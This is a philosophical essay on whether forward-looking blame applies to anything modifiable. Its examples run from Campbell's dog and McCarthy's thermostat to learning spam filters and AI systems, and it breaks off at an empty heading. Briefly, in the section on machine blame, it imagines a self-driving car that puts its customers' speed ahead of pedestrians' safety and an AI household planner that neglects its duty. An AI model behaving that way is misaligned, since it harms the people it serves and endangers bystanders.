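# Does forward-looking blame apply to anything that can be modified? Thermostats, dogs, children and AI systems

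## Forward-looking blame and the objection that it applies too widely

Forward-looking blame is blame justified by its good effects, especially on the later behaviour of whoever is blamed. On this view, a parent is right to scold a ten-year-old for lying if the scolding makes the child more truthful. On the more familiar, backward-looking view, wrongdoers deserve blame for what they did, whatever effects the blame has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, forward-looking theories were influential in the earlier twentieth century, had lost favour by the last decades of the century and have recently found defenders again.

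The overextension objection, raised since at least 1951, is that forward-looking blame would apply to every system that correction improves, including systems that nobody thinks blameworthy. If improvement is what makes blame proper, then dogs would seem to be proper objects of blame, because scolding improves them. So would a spam filter that stops hiding invoices once its owner has marked a few of them as wanted. The class of candidates is very large, because nearly everything that behaves at all is a modifiable system, meaning that doing something to it can change how it behaves later. Even a thermostat qualifies, since its owner can turn the dial.

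### Three questions about blame

Blame is a response to the judgement that a person is morally responsible for something wrong or bad. The response may be a rebuke, a penalty or only unexpressed resentment. Being morally responsible for something requires more than causing it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame for it.

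Deciding whether to blame involves three questions that people easily confuse. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. The first question is whether she is a fit target of blame, meaning the kind of being that people can properly blame. She is, because she is a competent adult. The second is whether she is blameworthy for this act. She is if she never looked at the label, but not if the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. The third is whether blaming her now would do any good. Even if she is blameworthy, a supervisor who berates her while the patient is still in danger may only make another mistake more likely.

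Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, makes much the same distinctions and adds that a person may also learn nothing from a rebuke because he does not respect whoever delivers it, though he is no less blameworthy for that.

The overextension objection concerns fitness. Nobody who raises it doubts that training a dog is useful, or that the dog took the food.

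### Schlick and Smart

Moritz Schlick was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who thought many traditional problems of metaphysics were not real problems. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he discussed responsibility in order to dismiss one of them, the problem of free will. If earlier causes fix every choice, as determinism holds, then it seems that nobody could have chosen otherwise, and so nobody is responsible for anything. Schlick thought this argument confused two kinds of law. The laws of a state compel people to act against their wishes, whereas laws of nature only describe what happens and compel nobody. He concluded that people are free, whatever caused their desires, unless someone compels them, for example by chaining them up or holding them at gunpoint.

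He therefore needed an account of responsibility that requires no more freedom than that, and he based it on the purpose of punishment. As Bonicalzi explains in *Free Will* (2024), Schlick thought it close to barbaric to believe that adding a second pain to the first could produce any good. He held that punishment is "an educative measure" that gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to try it. On this account, asking who is responsible means asking where to apply the motive.

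The account matches a surprising number of ordinary judgments about blame. When a robber forces a cashier at gunpoint to open the safe, the robber is to blame because his motives are the ones that need to change. People with severe mental impairments are exempt from punishment because threats and promises would not change what they do. A great-grandparent from whom a criminal inherited his vices is not blamed, since nobody can measure that contribution and the great-grandparent generally can't be influenced now.

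Thirty years later, Smart (1961) made a similar case in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* with two schoolboys who neglect their homework. Tommy is so stupid that he will be just as negligent next time whether his teacher threatens him, coaxes him or keeps temptation out of his way. The other boy is merely lazy. His surroundings may wholly determine whether he does his homework, but they include a schoolmaster whose threats can change what he does. So there is a practical reason to hold the lazy boy responsible but not Tommy, and a wholehearted determinist can accept it.

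According to Smart, blaming someone means rating the behaviour as bad (he called this "dispraise") and believing that the person would have refrained if he had had a motive to. Any penalty that follows is meant to provide that motive next time.

Both philosophers decide who is an appropriate target of blame by asking on whom it would work. This test achieves their aim of making responsibility independent of the metaphysics of free will. But it doesn't require the target to have understanding or to be a person.

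### Campbell's dog

C. A. Campbell, a philosopher at Glasgow who believed that free choices break the chain of causes, replied to Schlick in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (*Mind*, October 1951). He first stated the definition that Schlick had never quite spelled out. By this definition, a man is morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment can improve his future conduct by affecting his motives for it. Schlick had claimed to be describing what people ordinarily mean by responsibility, so Campbell tested the definition against what people ordinarily say.

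A dog steals the chops meant for its master's lunch. The master can change the dog's motives by punishing it, so that it behaves better the next time chops are within reach. The dog is therefore morally responsible for the theft under the definition. But people do not ordinarily hold dogs morally responsible, so the definition does not match what they mean by moral responsibility.

Campbell's explanation for why they don't was that they suppose the dog "couldn't help it", because its action was part of an unbroken chain of causes and effects. They do not usually suppose this of a human thief. He concluded that ordinary responsibility requires "contra-causal" freedom, a power to act in ways that earlier causes do not fix. He was defending free will as a genuine problem, and he used the dog as evidence about what the word "responsible" implies.

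His other examples include the dead wrongdoer, whom no punishment can reach. Another is the criminal who had a vicious upbringing. People make allowances for him and pity him more than they blame him, although there is no reason to think his motives are easier or harder to influence than anyone else's. A third is the sincere, muddle-headed man who pursues what he takes to be his duty, at great personal sacrifice and with real danger to the public. Most people would feel entitled to pressure him to stop, but they would not conclude that he was wicked, and might even think well of him.

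The muddle-headed man is a problem for Schlick because pressure on him would be useful but blame would be out of place. A defender of Schlick cannot exclude him by adding a rule that only humans count, since he is a competent adult. His case raises the question of whether he is blameworthy for this particular act, whereas the dog's case raises the question of whether the animal is a fit target for blame at all.

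Bonicalzi partly defends Schlick. She argues that what mattered to him was whether one can in theory identify the agent in whom the causes of an act converge, not whether anyone can actually catch the culprit. That may help with culprits who are out of reach, but it doesn't address the objection that forward-looking blame also applies to a dog, which is within reach.

Most people share Campbell's verdict on the dog, but his explanation of it is more open to dispute. People might excuse the dog because it doesn't know that taking the chops is wrong, and a determinist can say the same. Bonicalzi notes that a number of scholars now think the everyday idea of free will fits contra-causal freedom much less well than Campbell assumed. Campbell also didn't base his positive case on animals. In *A Reply to Mr. Nowell-Smith*, a later appendix answering a critic, he called the evidence of introspection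 central, and we can't get that evidence by observing a dog.

Later critics have mostly kept the dog and left contra-causal freedom alone. In Jefferson's statement of the charge, causation does not come up. When an owner rewards or punishes a dog to shape its habits, the owner is not holding the dog responsible, and on Smart's account it becomes hard to say how holding a person responsible differs from conditioning. (Jefferson is herself a forward-looking theorist, with a revised account that aims blame at moral understanding as well as behaviour.)

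### Strawson's two attitudes

P. F. Strawson made a deeper version of the complaint in his British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He addressed philosophers he called optimists, who thought that blame and punishment would survive if determinism were true, because these practices would still regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. Strawson agreed that the practices would survive, but said that their usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for them as people understand them.

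Strawson illustrated what he thought was missing with the example of someone who treads on another person's hand. It may hurt just as much when he does it by accident, while trying to help, as when he does it out of contempt, but the resentment differs because it responds to the will behind the act. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings also respond to that will, and they all rest on a demand that people show one another some goodwill. Someone who is open to such feelings about another person takes what Strawson called the participant attitude, and deals with that person as a party to a relationship.

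He contrasted it with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as somebody to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. This attitude can include pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can fight someone we see wholly in this way, and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

Strawson also distinguished two kinds of plea that people make on a wrongdoer's behalf. Someone who says "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" accepts that others may demand goodwill from the man, and denies only that this injury showed a lack of it. Such pleas bear on whether he is blameworthy for the act. Someone who says "He's only a child", or that a man is living in a world of delusion, is asking people to relax the demand itself. These pleas bear on whether he is a fit target for blame at all. But taking the objective attitude towards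 someone doesn't prove that he is unfit for blame. Strawson observed that people can take it for a while towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of involvement.

He charged the optimists with describing blame entirely from the objective side, in the vocabulary of policy, treatment and control. Smart's schoolmaster fits the charge rather well. As Smart tells it, nothing the schoolmaster does to the lazy boy differs in kind from what a trainer does to a dog. That would explain why Campbell's dog passes Schlick's test, which came from the management of behaviour, where dogs and boys are much alike. R. Jay Wallace, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the related criticism that Smart's theory leaves out the attitudes involved in blame, which look back at the individual who did wrong.

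Strawson's account does not require a break in the chain of causes. People suspend resentment towards a deluded man because he is incapable of ordinary relationships, not because they think causes determined his behaviour. If determinism is true, causes determined everybody's behaviour, and nobody proposes to suspend resentment towards one particular person on that ground. Strawson did not discuss Campbell's dog, but his explanation would also cover it, and would do so better than Campbell's own.

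Strawson also accepted that everyone has some belief in the usefulness of condemning and punishing, and that people may have good reason to change a practice that turns out not to work. Forward-looking theorists have used this concession. Jefferson argues that they can accommodate resentment and guilt, since these emotions may be among the things that make people behave better. That answers the complaint that the theory has no room for such feelings. It is less clear that it answers the complaint that the theory gives blame the wrong sort of basis, because a person who resents an insult is responding to the insult, and would be puzzled to hear that the resentment was appropriate because of its benefits.

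### The objection in premises

Set out in steps, the overextension objection runs as follows.

1. If blaming a being would improve its later behaviour, that being is a fit target of blame.
2. To correct a being for something it did is to blame it.
3. Correcting a dog improves its later behaviour.
4. Fitness for blame is all or nothing: whatever is a fit target at all is one in the way an adult human is.
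5. So a dog is a fit target of blame in the way an adult human is.
6. But a dog is not a fit target of blame in that way.

Step 5 follows from the four before it and contradicts step 6, so at least one of the other steps must be rejected. Critics of forward-looking blame reject premise 1, the theory's test of who may be blamed, and conclude that the theory fails. Campbell never stated premises 2 and 4, which seem too obvious to mention until someone tries to answer him.

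The boldest reply accepts the conclusion and denies premise 6. It holds that dogs are fit targets of blame and that common opinion is wrong about them. Schlick cannot easily give this reply, because *Problems of Ethics* appeals to ordinary usage, but a philosopher who wants to reform ordinary usage can. *Get Smart* (2021), an article in *The Monist*, defends a theory of responsibility as influenceability, which is the natural starting point for such a reply. The reformer must also show that the revision is an improvement. Jefferson asks this of anyone whose theory revises common opinion, and grants that most theories of responsibility do so somewhere.

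If forward-looking blame applies to anything that can be modified, a fair amount of common opinion needs revising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people generally take non-human animals and very young children to lack the powers that responsibility requires. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, allows that dogs playing in a park may be agents of some sort and that they follow tacit rules. But those rules are not moral ones, and dogs, like computers and cars, are not moral agents. In Delon's view, only moral agents are open to resentment and the other attitudes Strawson described.

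Most defenders of forward-looking blame prefer to amend premise 1 by adding a capacity condition, which specifies an ability that a being must have before the good effects of blaming it count as a reason to blame it. One candidate is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act accordingly. A more demanding candidate is normative competence, the ability to grasp moral considerations as moral and govern one's conduct by them. A dog that has learned to leave the chops alone may have some reasons-responsiveness, but few people, if any, credit it with normative competence.

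Those who think blame is a move in a social practice dispute premise 2. Participants in the practice of giving and asking for reasons make claims, face challenges, and must defend or withdraw what they claimed. On this view, to blame someone is to issue such a challenge. Smacking a dog on the nose makes no claim that the dog could dispute, so it is not blame, however well it works. The reply draws partly on Strawson's contrast between quarrelling with a man and merely fighting him. Whether it excludes dogs depends on how much the practice requires of its participants. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, argues that young children and nonhuman animals may qualify as participants in practices of moral responsibility.

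That leaves premise 4, which is true on a threshold view, where a being either is a fit target of blame or is not. It is false on a graded view, where a being can be a fit target to some degree. A dog might be one very slightly, a six-year-old child rather more, and an adult fully. The argument then shows only that dogs are fit targets to some small extent, which is much less absurd than step 5. Campbell thought that a bad upbringing lessens a man's responsibility for what he does, but this is a matter of how responsible someone who is plainly a fit target is for an act. It doesn't follow that being a fit target also comes in degrees.

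Nobody is likely to dispute premise 3 for dogs, but premises 2 and 3 are both less certain for machines. Schlick wrote about motives, which dogs have and thermostats lack in any ordinary sense, so his wording already excludes some machines. A version of the theory that mentions only improved behaviour does not exclude them in this way.

With a language model, the kind of correction also matters. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing each new piece from the text so far. Its weights are the stored numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. In training, software runs the model over a great mass of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller, more targeted set of examples or ratings, and it changes how the model responds for everyone who uses the new version.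 In-context correction leaves the weights unchanged. When a user writes that the last answer was wrong, the software adds those words to the text from which the model computes its next answer, which may then be better. The effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves a note of it for later ones. A user who types "that was careless" is at least doing something that looks like blaming, but an engineer who fine-tunes the model may change it far more lastingly without reproaching it at all.

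## A thermostat: being changed by blame and being changed by something else

A simple thermostat has a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a dial that sets the temperature the owner wants (the set point), and a switch that controls the heating. With the dial at 20 degrees, the switch turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off when it warms to 21. In between, it leaves the heating as it is, which keeps the furnace from turning on and off every few minutes.

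Suppose the owner finds her bedroom stifling every night. She can turn the dial down to 17, and the thermostat will keep the room cooler from then on. She can also tell the thermostat that it is a disgrace. This does nothing, because no part of the device converts sound into a change of set point. (If she stood close enough, her breath might warm the sensor and turn the heating off early, but reciting a poem would do that too.)

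A thermostat can be modified, but not by blame. The same can be true of people. A shop assistant who keeps misreading the price labels may stop once he gets glasses, whereas a scolding would only have upset him. Someone who believes in forward-looking blame can be glad of the glasses without concluding that the assistant was to blame for the mistakes.

Blaming a thermostat does not improve it, and the crudest form of the overextension objection overlooks this. It argues that because improvement justifies blame, and turning the dial improves a thermostat, thermostats are fit targets of blame. But premise 1 of the objection concerns beings that *blaming* would improve. A critic could fall back on premise 2, that correcting something is a way of blaming it. That is somewhat plausible when the correction is a smack on a dog's nose, but hardly plausible when it is a quarter turn of a dial.

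### Two better thermostats

The critic can offer a better example: a thermostat that records every time its owner overrides it by hand. After she has turned it down at eleven on several nights, it starts turning itself down at that time. It gets something wrong, she corrects it, and it does better afterwards, much as the dog does.

This learning thermostat improves through correction, but it isn't clear that anybody has blamed it. The owner may turn the dial because she thinks the thermostat has let the room get too warm or because she is going away for the weekend, or she may knock it while dusting. The device records the same override and adjusts in the same way each time. Any disapproval she feels plays no part in the change, so the critic still needs premise 2.

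Now suppose that the maker instead adds a microphone and a circuit that lowers the set point by two degrees whenever it detects an angry voice. The owner comes home to an overheated flat and shouts at the thermostat that it is useless. The flat cools down and stays cooler. Blame has now improved the thermostat's behaviour, so premise 1 implies, without premise 2, that the thermostat is a fit target. Yet hardly anyone would think that adding a microphone could make a thermostat something people can properly blame. The distinction between being modifiable and being modifiable by blame therefore answers the crude objection but not this one.

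A defender of forward-looking blame might answer that the microphone thermostat responds to noise and not to blame. It would also cool the flat when the owner shouted at a televised football match, or when she shouted that she was freezing. A quiet "I expected better of you" would have no effect. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that there is at least some reason to extend blame to AI systems, but that blame can modify a system's behaviour only if the system can recognise blame as such and process it in a way that eventually changes what it does. The thermostat detects only loudness and pitch, so it doesn't meet that requirement.

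A thermostat might respond to blame if its maker replaced the circuit with a language model that classifies what the owner says, ignores her remarks about the football, and adjusts the heating according to her complaints. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle in principle to such machines, since registering blame and using it as feedback is just a form of learning. They imagine a system that trains on a large database of examples of blame and then updates itself from new ones. They also imagine a simpler system that signals that people have been blaming it, leaving a human supervisor to decide whether to alter its priorities. A thermostat that tallied complaints for the landlord, who then turned the dial, would nearly fit that description.

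With a good enough classifier, the thermostat could distinguish blame from cheering about as well as the owner's friends can. But it would still be a device for keeping a room at a certain temperature, and calling it a fit target of blame would sound no more plausible than before. Better detection of blame therefore does not supply whatever the thermostat lacks.

### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

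People blame someone for doing something. Rain can ruin a picnic, but it has no goal in doing so. Perhaps a fit target of blame must at least be an agent, and thermostats don't qualify because they are not agents.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives an undemanding definition of an intentional agent. Such an agent has representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are, and motivational states, which encode its desires or goals. It can also interact with its environment by pursuing those goals in line with its beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three conditions. The motivational condition suits Schlick's version of forward-looking blame particularly well, because his version works through motives.

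A thermostat does not fail these conditions as obviously as one might expect. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, credited even the simplest thermostat with exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace. Taken at face value, this description includes a representational state, a motivational state and an action based on them.

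McCarthy admitted that he ascribed beliefs to thermostats partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy, and that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat. He still thought it legitimate. His rule was that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Such ascriptions are most useful for complicated systems whose inner workings we can't see, but it is easier to see what they involve in a thermostat. McCarthy also saw a modest advantage in describing thermostats this way, since the same few beliefs describe all of them even though they measure and represent temperature by various mechanisms.

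He gave an example from his own house. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. Neither was mistaken. Another controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Saying that a person tried but couldn't excuses her, while saying it of the heating only helps the plumber find the fault. So we can use much of the vocabulary of agency without having anybody to accuse or excuse.

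McCarthy's account helps to explain why. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so that one could grant a machine a belief without granting it the rest of a mind. His thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, or about who won the battle of Waterloo. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) added that it doesn't know it is a thermostat. He compared the thermostat to the number one, a simple limiting case that a general theory should include, and a stone to zero.

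The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar position from a theory of belief. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict, in large part, by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act accordingly. Dennett saw that everything might count as having beliefs on this theory. One could correctly predict that the lectern in his lecture room would stay put by saying that it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excluded the lectern because this interpretation gave people no predictive power they didn't already have.

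The thermostat barely passes this test, and Dennett called it a "degenerate" case. It cannot have the concept of heat, since the same control mechanism, attached to different instruments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognize huddled, shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes its states more definitely about the temperature of this room. Dennett thought there was "no magic moment" at which such a device begins to represent the world. A human being differs from a thermostat in degree, though enormously.

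The ear in Dennett's example gives the device another source of information about the room, which it can combine with information from the eye and the geography. The microphone in the angry-voice thermostat is connected only to the set point, and an electrician could rewire it to dim the lights instead. So making a machine sensitive to blame does not by itself make it more of an agent.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who considered himself on Dennett's side, thought that Dennett did not need to attribute beliefs and wants to thermostats. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes what he called the unity condition, under which talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagined a water creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical.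 That description covers everything the creature does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. But when an animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, only the idea of getting food unifies those episodes.

The simple thermostat is like the creature with the tentacles. It closes a switch when its sensor falls below one temperature and opens it above another, and there is nothing else to explain. McCarthy's observation that the same beliefs describe every thermostat doesn't change this, because "turns the heating on when the room is too cold" also describes every thermostat, without mentioning beliefs. Bennett accepted that the justification for attributing beliefs comes in degrees, but thought that for some things there is none. For him it depends on how complex a thing's behaviour is, whether the thing is an animal or an artefact.

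The thermostat meets List's conditions on McCarthy's generous reading of "belief" and "goal", but not on Bennett's stricter one. List suggests that some systems with limited capacities may be advanced tools rather than genuinely autonomous agents, and his examples of limited capacity include a robotic floor cleaner. The stricter reading seems better because it gives a reason to exclude the thermostat that does not depend on already wanting to exclude it.

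### What minimal agency lets in

A forward-looking theorist could therefore amend premise 1 so that the good effects of blaming something count only if it is an agent in List's sense. On Bennett's reading, this excludes the microphone thermostat. It doesn't exclude Campbell's dog, which wanted the chops, saw them and took them. If the chops had been on a high shelf, the dog might have climbed on a chair, and if the kitchen door had been shut, it might have waited for somebody to open it. These movements have in common only that they are ways of getting the chops, which is the pattern Bennett requires. Since scolding also works on dogs, the amended premise still makes the dog a fit target, and the original objection applies again.

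Altehenger and Menges argue more generally that minimal agency is not enough for blameworthiness. They note that toddlers, people with severe cognitive disabilities, psychopaths and many non-human animals all meet List's conditions. They say that whether any of these can be blameworthy seems to be an open question, which it would not be if minimal agency were enough. Philosophers who are sceptical about blame usually distinguish agency from blameworthiness too. Derk Pereboom, for instance, argues that luck and determinism undermine the agency that a certain kind of blameworthiness requires, but not that they stop people from acting on their beliefs and desires.

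Many AI systems qualify too. Altehenger and Menges assume this without arguing for it, but they assume only states that work somewhat like beliefs and desires, not consciousness or emotions. The assumption is easy to accept for some programs. In one of Dennett's examples, a chess computer avoids taking a knight because it "knows" that doing so would lose its rook. Its moves vary across a vast number of positions, but they all help it to win. Yet it is hard to see what such a program could do within a game of chess that would make it a fit target of blame.

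The chess program doesn't change when its opponent insults it, so premise 1 would not apply to it anyway. But a machine could be both an agent in List's sense and modifiable by blame. Dennett's improved thermostat, with its eye, its ear and its knowledge of Winnipeg, would be an example. Suppose its owner blames it, saying, "You useless thing, it's freezing in here." The thermostat takes the remark as evidence that the room is cold, turns up the heating, and keeps the room warmer on later evenings.

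The thermostat would have responded just as well to "It's rather cold in here", because it used only the information about the temperature. A man who had promised to keep the fire going but let it go out would also understand from the same outburst that he had had a reason to look after the fire and had failed to act on it. Taking a rebuke in that way requires some form of reasons-responsiveness, which is more than having beliefs about the room and a goal for its temperature.

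## A spam filter that learns from corrections: accepting that machines can be blamed

Instead of adding a requirement of that kind, a forward-looking theorist can accept that people can properly blame a machine if doing so improves it. A spam filter is a better example than a thermostat because it usually has a button for reporting its mistakes.

A simple filter scores words by counting. For each word, it counts how many messages containing it are in the spam folder and how many are among the wanted mail. The word's score is the share that are spam. Suppose "invoice" has appeared in 30 messages filed as spam and 10 filed as wanted. The word alone then gives 30/40 = 0.75. If the filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, it will block the next message about an invoice. (A working filter would combine the scores of many words, but one is enough here.)

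The user runs a small business. After a supplier rings about an unpaid bill, she looks in the spam folder, finds 20 real invoices among the 30 messages, and marks them as wanted. Each click moves one message from the first count to the second, so the total stays at 40 and the score falls by 0.025. After ten clicks the score is 0.5, too low to block anything. After twenty it is 10/40 = 0.25, and the next invoice gets through.

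The filter did something it should not have done, its user responded negatively to the fault, and it now does better. If improved behaviour is all that justifies blame, this case has everything that justified blame requires. Premise 2 of the overextension objection, that to correct a being for something it did is to blame it, is also more plausible here than in the case of the learning thermostat. The thermostat's owner may turn the dial without disapproving of anything, whereas a "Not spam" button has little use except to report a mistake.

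### Blame without a boundary

Someone who accepts the result denies premise 6, for filters as well as for dogs. On this view, blaming is shaping behaviour by responding negatively to faults, and it isn't limited to a special class of beings. A frown works on most adults, a sharp word on a dog and a click on a filter. They think blaming a filter sounds absurd only because people imagine somebody resenting it, when resentment is just one way of blaming, suited to creatures that mind being resented.

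The view has the advantage of requiring no account of what goes on inside the target, so it avoids the dispute about whether thermostats have beliefs. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, observes that if being responsible means being susceptible to praise and blame, robots that responded adequately to both could count as fully responsible. This would not satisfy all ordinary intuitions, but she thinks someone who holds this view is well placed to argue for revising ordinary practice.

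Altehenger and Menges also accept blaming machines, but more cautiously. They hold that it makes sense to blame AI systems, but leave open the separate question of whether AI systems can be blameworthy. They can therefore recommend blaming some machines without denying premise 6.

### What people gain by blaming a machine

Their argument rests on a principle about the functions of blame, meaning its good effects. If blaming things of a certain type would still serve enough of these functions, people have a pro tanto reason to extend blame to them, which is a reason that others may outweigh.

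Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution because they doubt there is anything good in a guilty party's suffering. The first function of blame they defend is changing the behaviour of whoever is blamed. They expect this to go more smoothly, in some respects, with machines that can learn from blame. A person may accept a criticism but fail to act on it through weakness of will, or may blame the critic in return. A well-designed machine would do neither. Once corrected, the spam filter lets the next invoice through.

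The other functions do not require the machine to learn. To illustrate them, Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety.

Blame can start a conversation about what was wrong with an action. When someone blames a friend for a mean joke, the friend can explain herself, learn how the joke came across and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of 2024, including chatbots, could take part in such a conversation, because they couldn't explain how they had reached their decisions. But people also discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can't reply, to sharpen their own moral judgement and avoid repeating those wrongs. Pedestrians could discuss the car for the same reasons.

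Blame is also a form of protest. Those who blame declare that a certain way of treating people is unacceptable, and they can do this even if their target never hears them, as when people protest against a dictator. Pedestrians who protest against the car's priorities show one another that their safety matters, whether or not the car can process the protest.

A third function of blame is signalling, an idea Altehenger and Menges take from the philosophers David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. When someone angrily rebukes a colleague for a racist joke, the victim learns that she has an ally, and bystanders learn something about the person who spoke up. Blame is often almost automatic and therefore hard to fake, which makes it useful evidence of what a person cares about. Much blame is expressed when the wrongdoer is absent. A customer who objected to a robot waiter that served white people first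 would send the same signals.

The last function comes from T. M. Scanlon, who holds that blaming someone means recognizing that he has damaged a relationship and adjusting one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges use the example of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. His most important duty is to draw up the staff plan, and if he did it carelessly, his employer might give the job to somebody else. They then replace the butler with an AI system that, after years of good service, starts putting the search for bargains ahead of the staff plan. This soon leads to many quarrels and needless dismissals, so the household stops relying on the system and orders another. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame, and compare it to withdrawing trust from a ferry company after an accident or playing less with a pet that has hurt its owner.

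The comparison with ferry companies and pets answers the complaint that only humans can be parties to relationships. It does less to show that giving up on the staff planner is blame, because the household would also replace a kettle that tripped the fuses. Scanlon's account would exclude the kettle, since a party to a relationship must be able to make decisions and to meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. But the household behaves the same way towards the kettle as towards the planner.

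The comparison with slaveholders and dictators has a similar gap. The slaveholders can't respond now, but they were competent adults when they did what people blame them for. Their case shows that blame can have a point even if its target will never respond, but it leaves open whether blame can have a point if the target was never fit to be blamed.

### Why blaming a machine might wrong nobody

Altehenger and Menges grant that blaming a machine is fully appropriate only if the machine is blameworthy. They have argued elsewhere, with Peter Schulte, that robots can be blameworthy. But they ask what would be wrong with blaming a machine that isn't.

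Blaming people who have done nothing to deserve it is usually considered unfair because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges reply that this objection assumes blame does harm. They suggest that to harm something, one must at least cause it bad experiences, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or lower its quality of life. They think it plausible that current and near-future AI systems have no conscious experiences. Such systems may have desires in a thin sense, but there is no general reason to think that blame frustrates those desires. It is also far from clear what a machine's interests or quality of life would be. If blame cannot harm a machine, the main moral reason for not blaming those who aren't blameworthy doesn't apply to it, and the good effects of blaming it may be enough to justify doing so.

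Even if the machine has no complaint about being blamed, people might, because blaming the car may distract attention from the company that designed it. Altehenger and Menges give three answers. Since they claim only a pro tanto reason to blame the machine, they can agree that people should sometimes blame the company alone. In other cases no human is blameworthy, so nobody escapes blame they deserve. And sometimes the culprit is absent and the victim needs support at once, which may justify rebuking the machine even if doing so causes some distraction.

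The third answer is the weakest. A bystander can express solidarity with an injured pedestrian and blame the right people by saying, "They should never have let that thing on the road."

### Gogoshin's rule-following robots

In *Robots as Ideal Moral Agents per the Moral Responsibility System* (2020), Dane Leigh Gogoshin, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, claims that robots are ideal by the standards of a particular system, which consists of people's practices of praising, blaming, rewarding and punishing one another. That condition, which is in the title, makes the claim less bold than it first sounds.

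In the 2021 paper, Gogoshin follows Strawson in looking to these practices to find out what a responsible agent is, and asks which ability they respond to and encourage. Her example is a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, but the resentment adds a sting. If the man cares only about avoiding that sting, he will turn up next time without having learned anything about promises. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly trains behaviour and improves a person's grasp of moral reasons only indirectly, if at all.

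She adds that people can't observe one another's motives and seldom ask why someone did the right thing. A man who helps a stranger to impress his colleagues gets the same thanks as one who helps out of kindness. The practices therefore require only the ability to follow moral norms reliably. A robot that followed moral rules would have that ability, though she leaves it to others to determine whether engineers can build one. Such a robot would comply by design, whereas people have to overcome selfish impulses. If reliable compliance makes someone a responsible agent, the robot would be one, and it would belong to the moral community as Strawson conceived it.

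In 2021, Gogoshin was partly recommending this and partly reducing the system to absurdity. She suggested keeping the bar for membership in the moral community where she had found it, partly because a higher one would probably exclude many human beings. But she declined to say whether admitting robots was desirable, and said that readers who objected should change the definition of responsibility or of the moral community. She values moral autonomy most, which means acting for the reasons that make an act right, and she did not think her robots had it.

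Gogoshin's later work criticizes the responsibility system. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) calls it "fundamentally flawed" and warns that blame can also train people to comply with bad norms. Her 2025 dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, treats moral autonomy as the true benchmark and argues that praise and blame do not reliably track or foster it. Her argument about robots is therefore best read as the criticism that a standard leaves out something important if a machine with no grasp of morality can meet it perfectly.

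So Gogoshin's view gives little support to someone who wants to blame spam filters. Gogoshin argues that some machines could be responsible but allows that it might never be appropriate to blame them, whereas Altehenger and Menges defend blaming machines that may not be responsible.

She also criticizes the simple theory's central assumption, that blame makes people behave better. In the 2024 paper she repeats the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota's early factories, where managers punished individual workers for mistakes. The workers hid small faults, which grew into large ones. The company later stopped blaming individuals and treated each reported fault as useful information, and its cars became known for their quality. The story is suggestive, but Toyota changed much else at the same time, including how much it listened to its workers, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement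 came from dropping blame.

The argument about robots is weak where it infers what people care about from what they can observe. People judge motives from behaviour, often badly, but they still care about the motives. They stop resenting a man who trod on their hand when they learn that he slipped, which would make no difference if only his behaviour mattered. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, also draws on Strawson and Scanlon, and argues that an interesting moral difference would remain even if robots behaved as well as humans or better.

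### Telling blame from feedback

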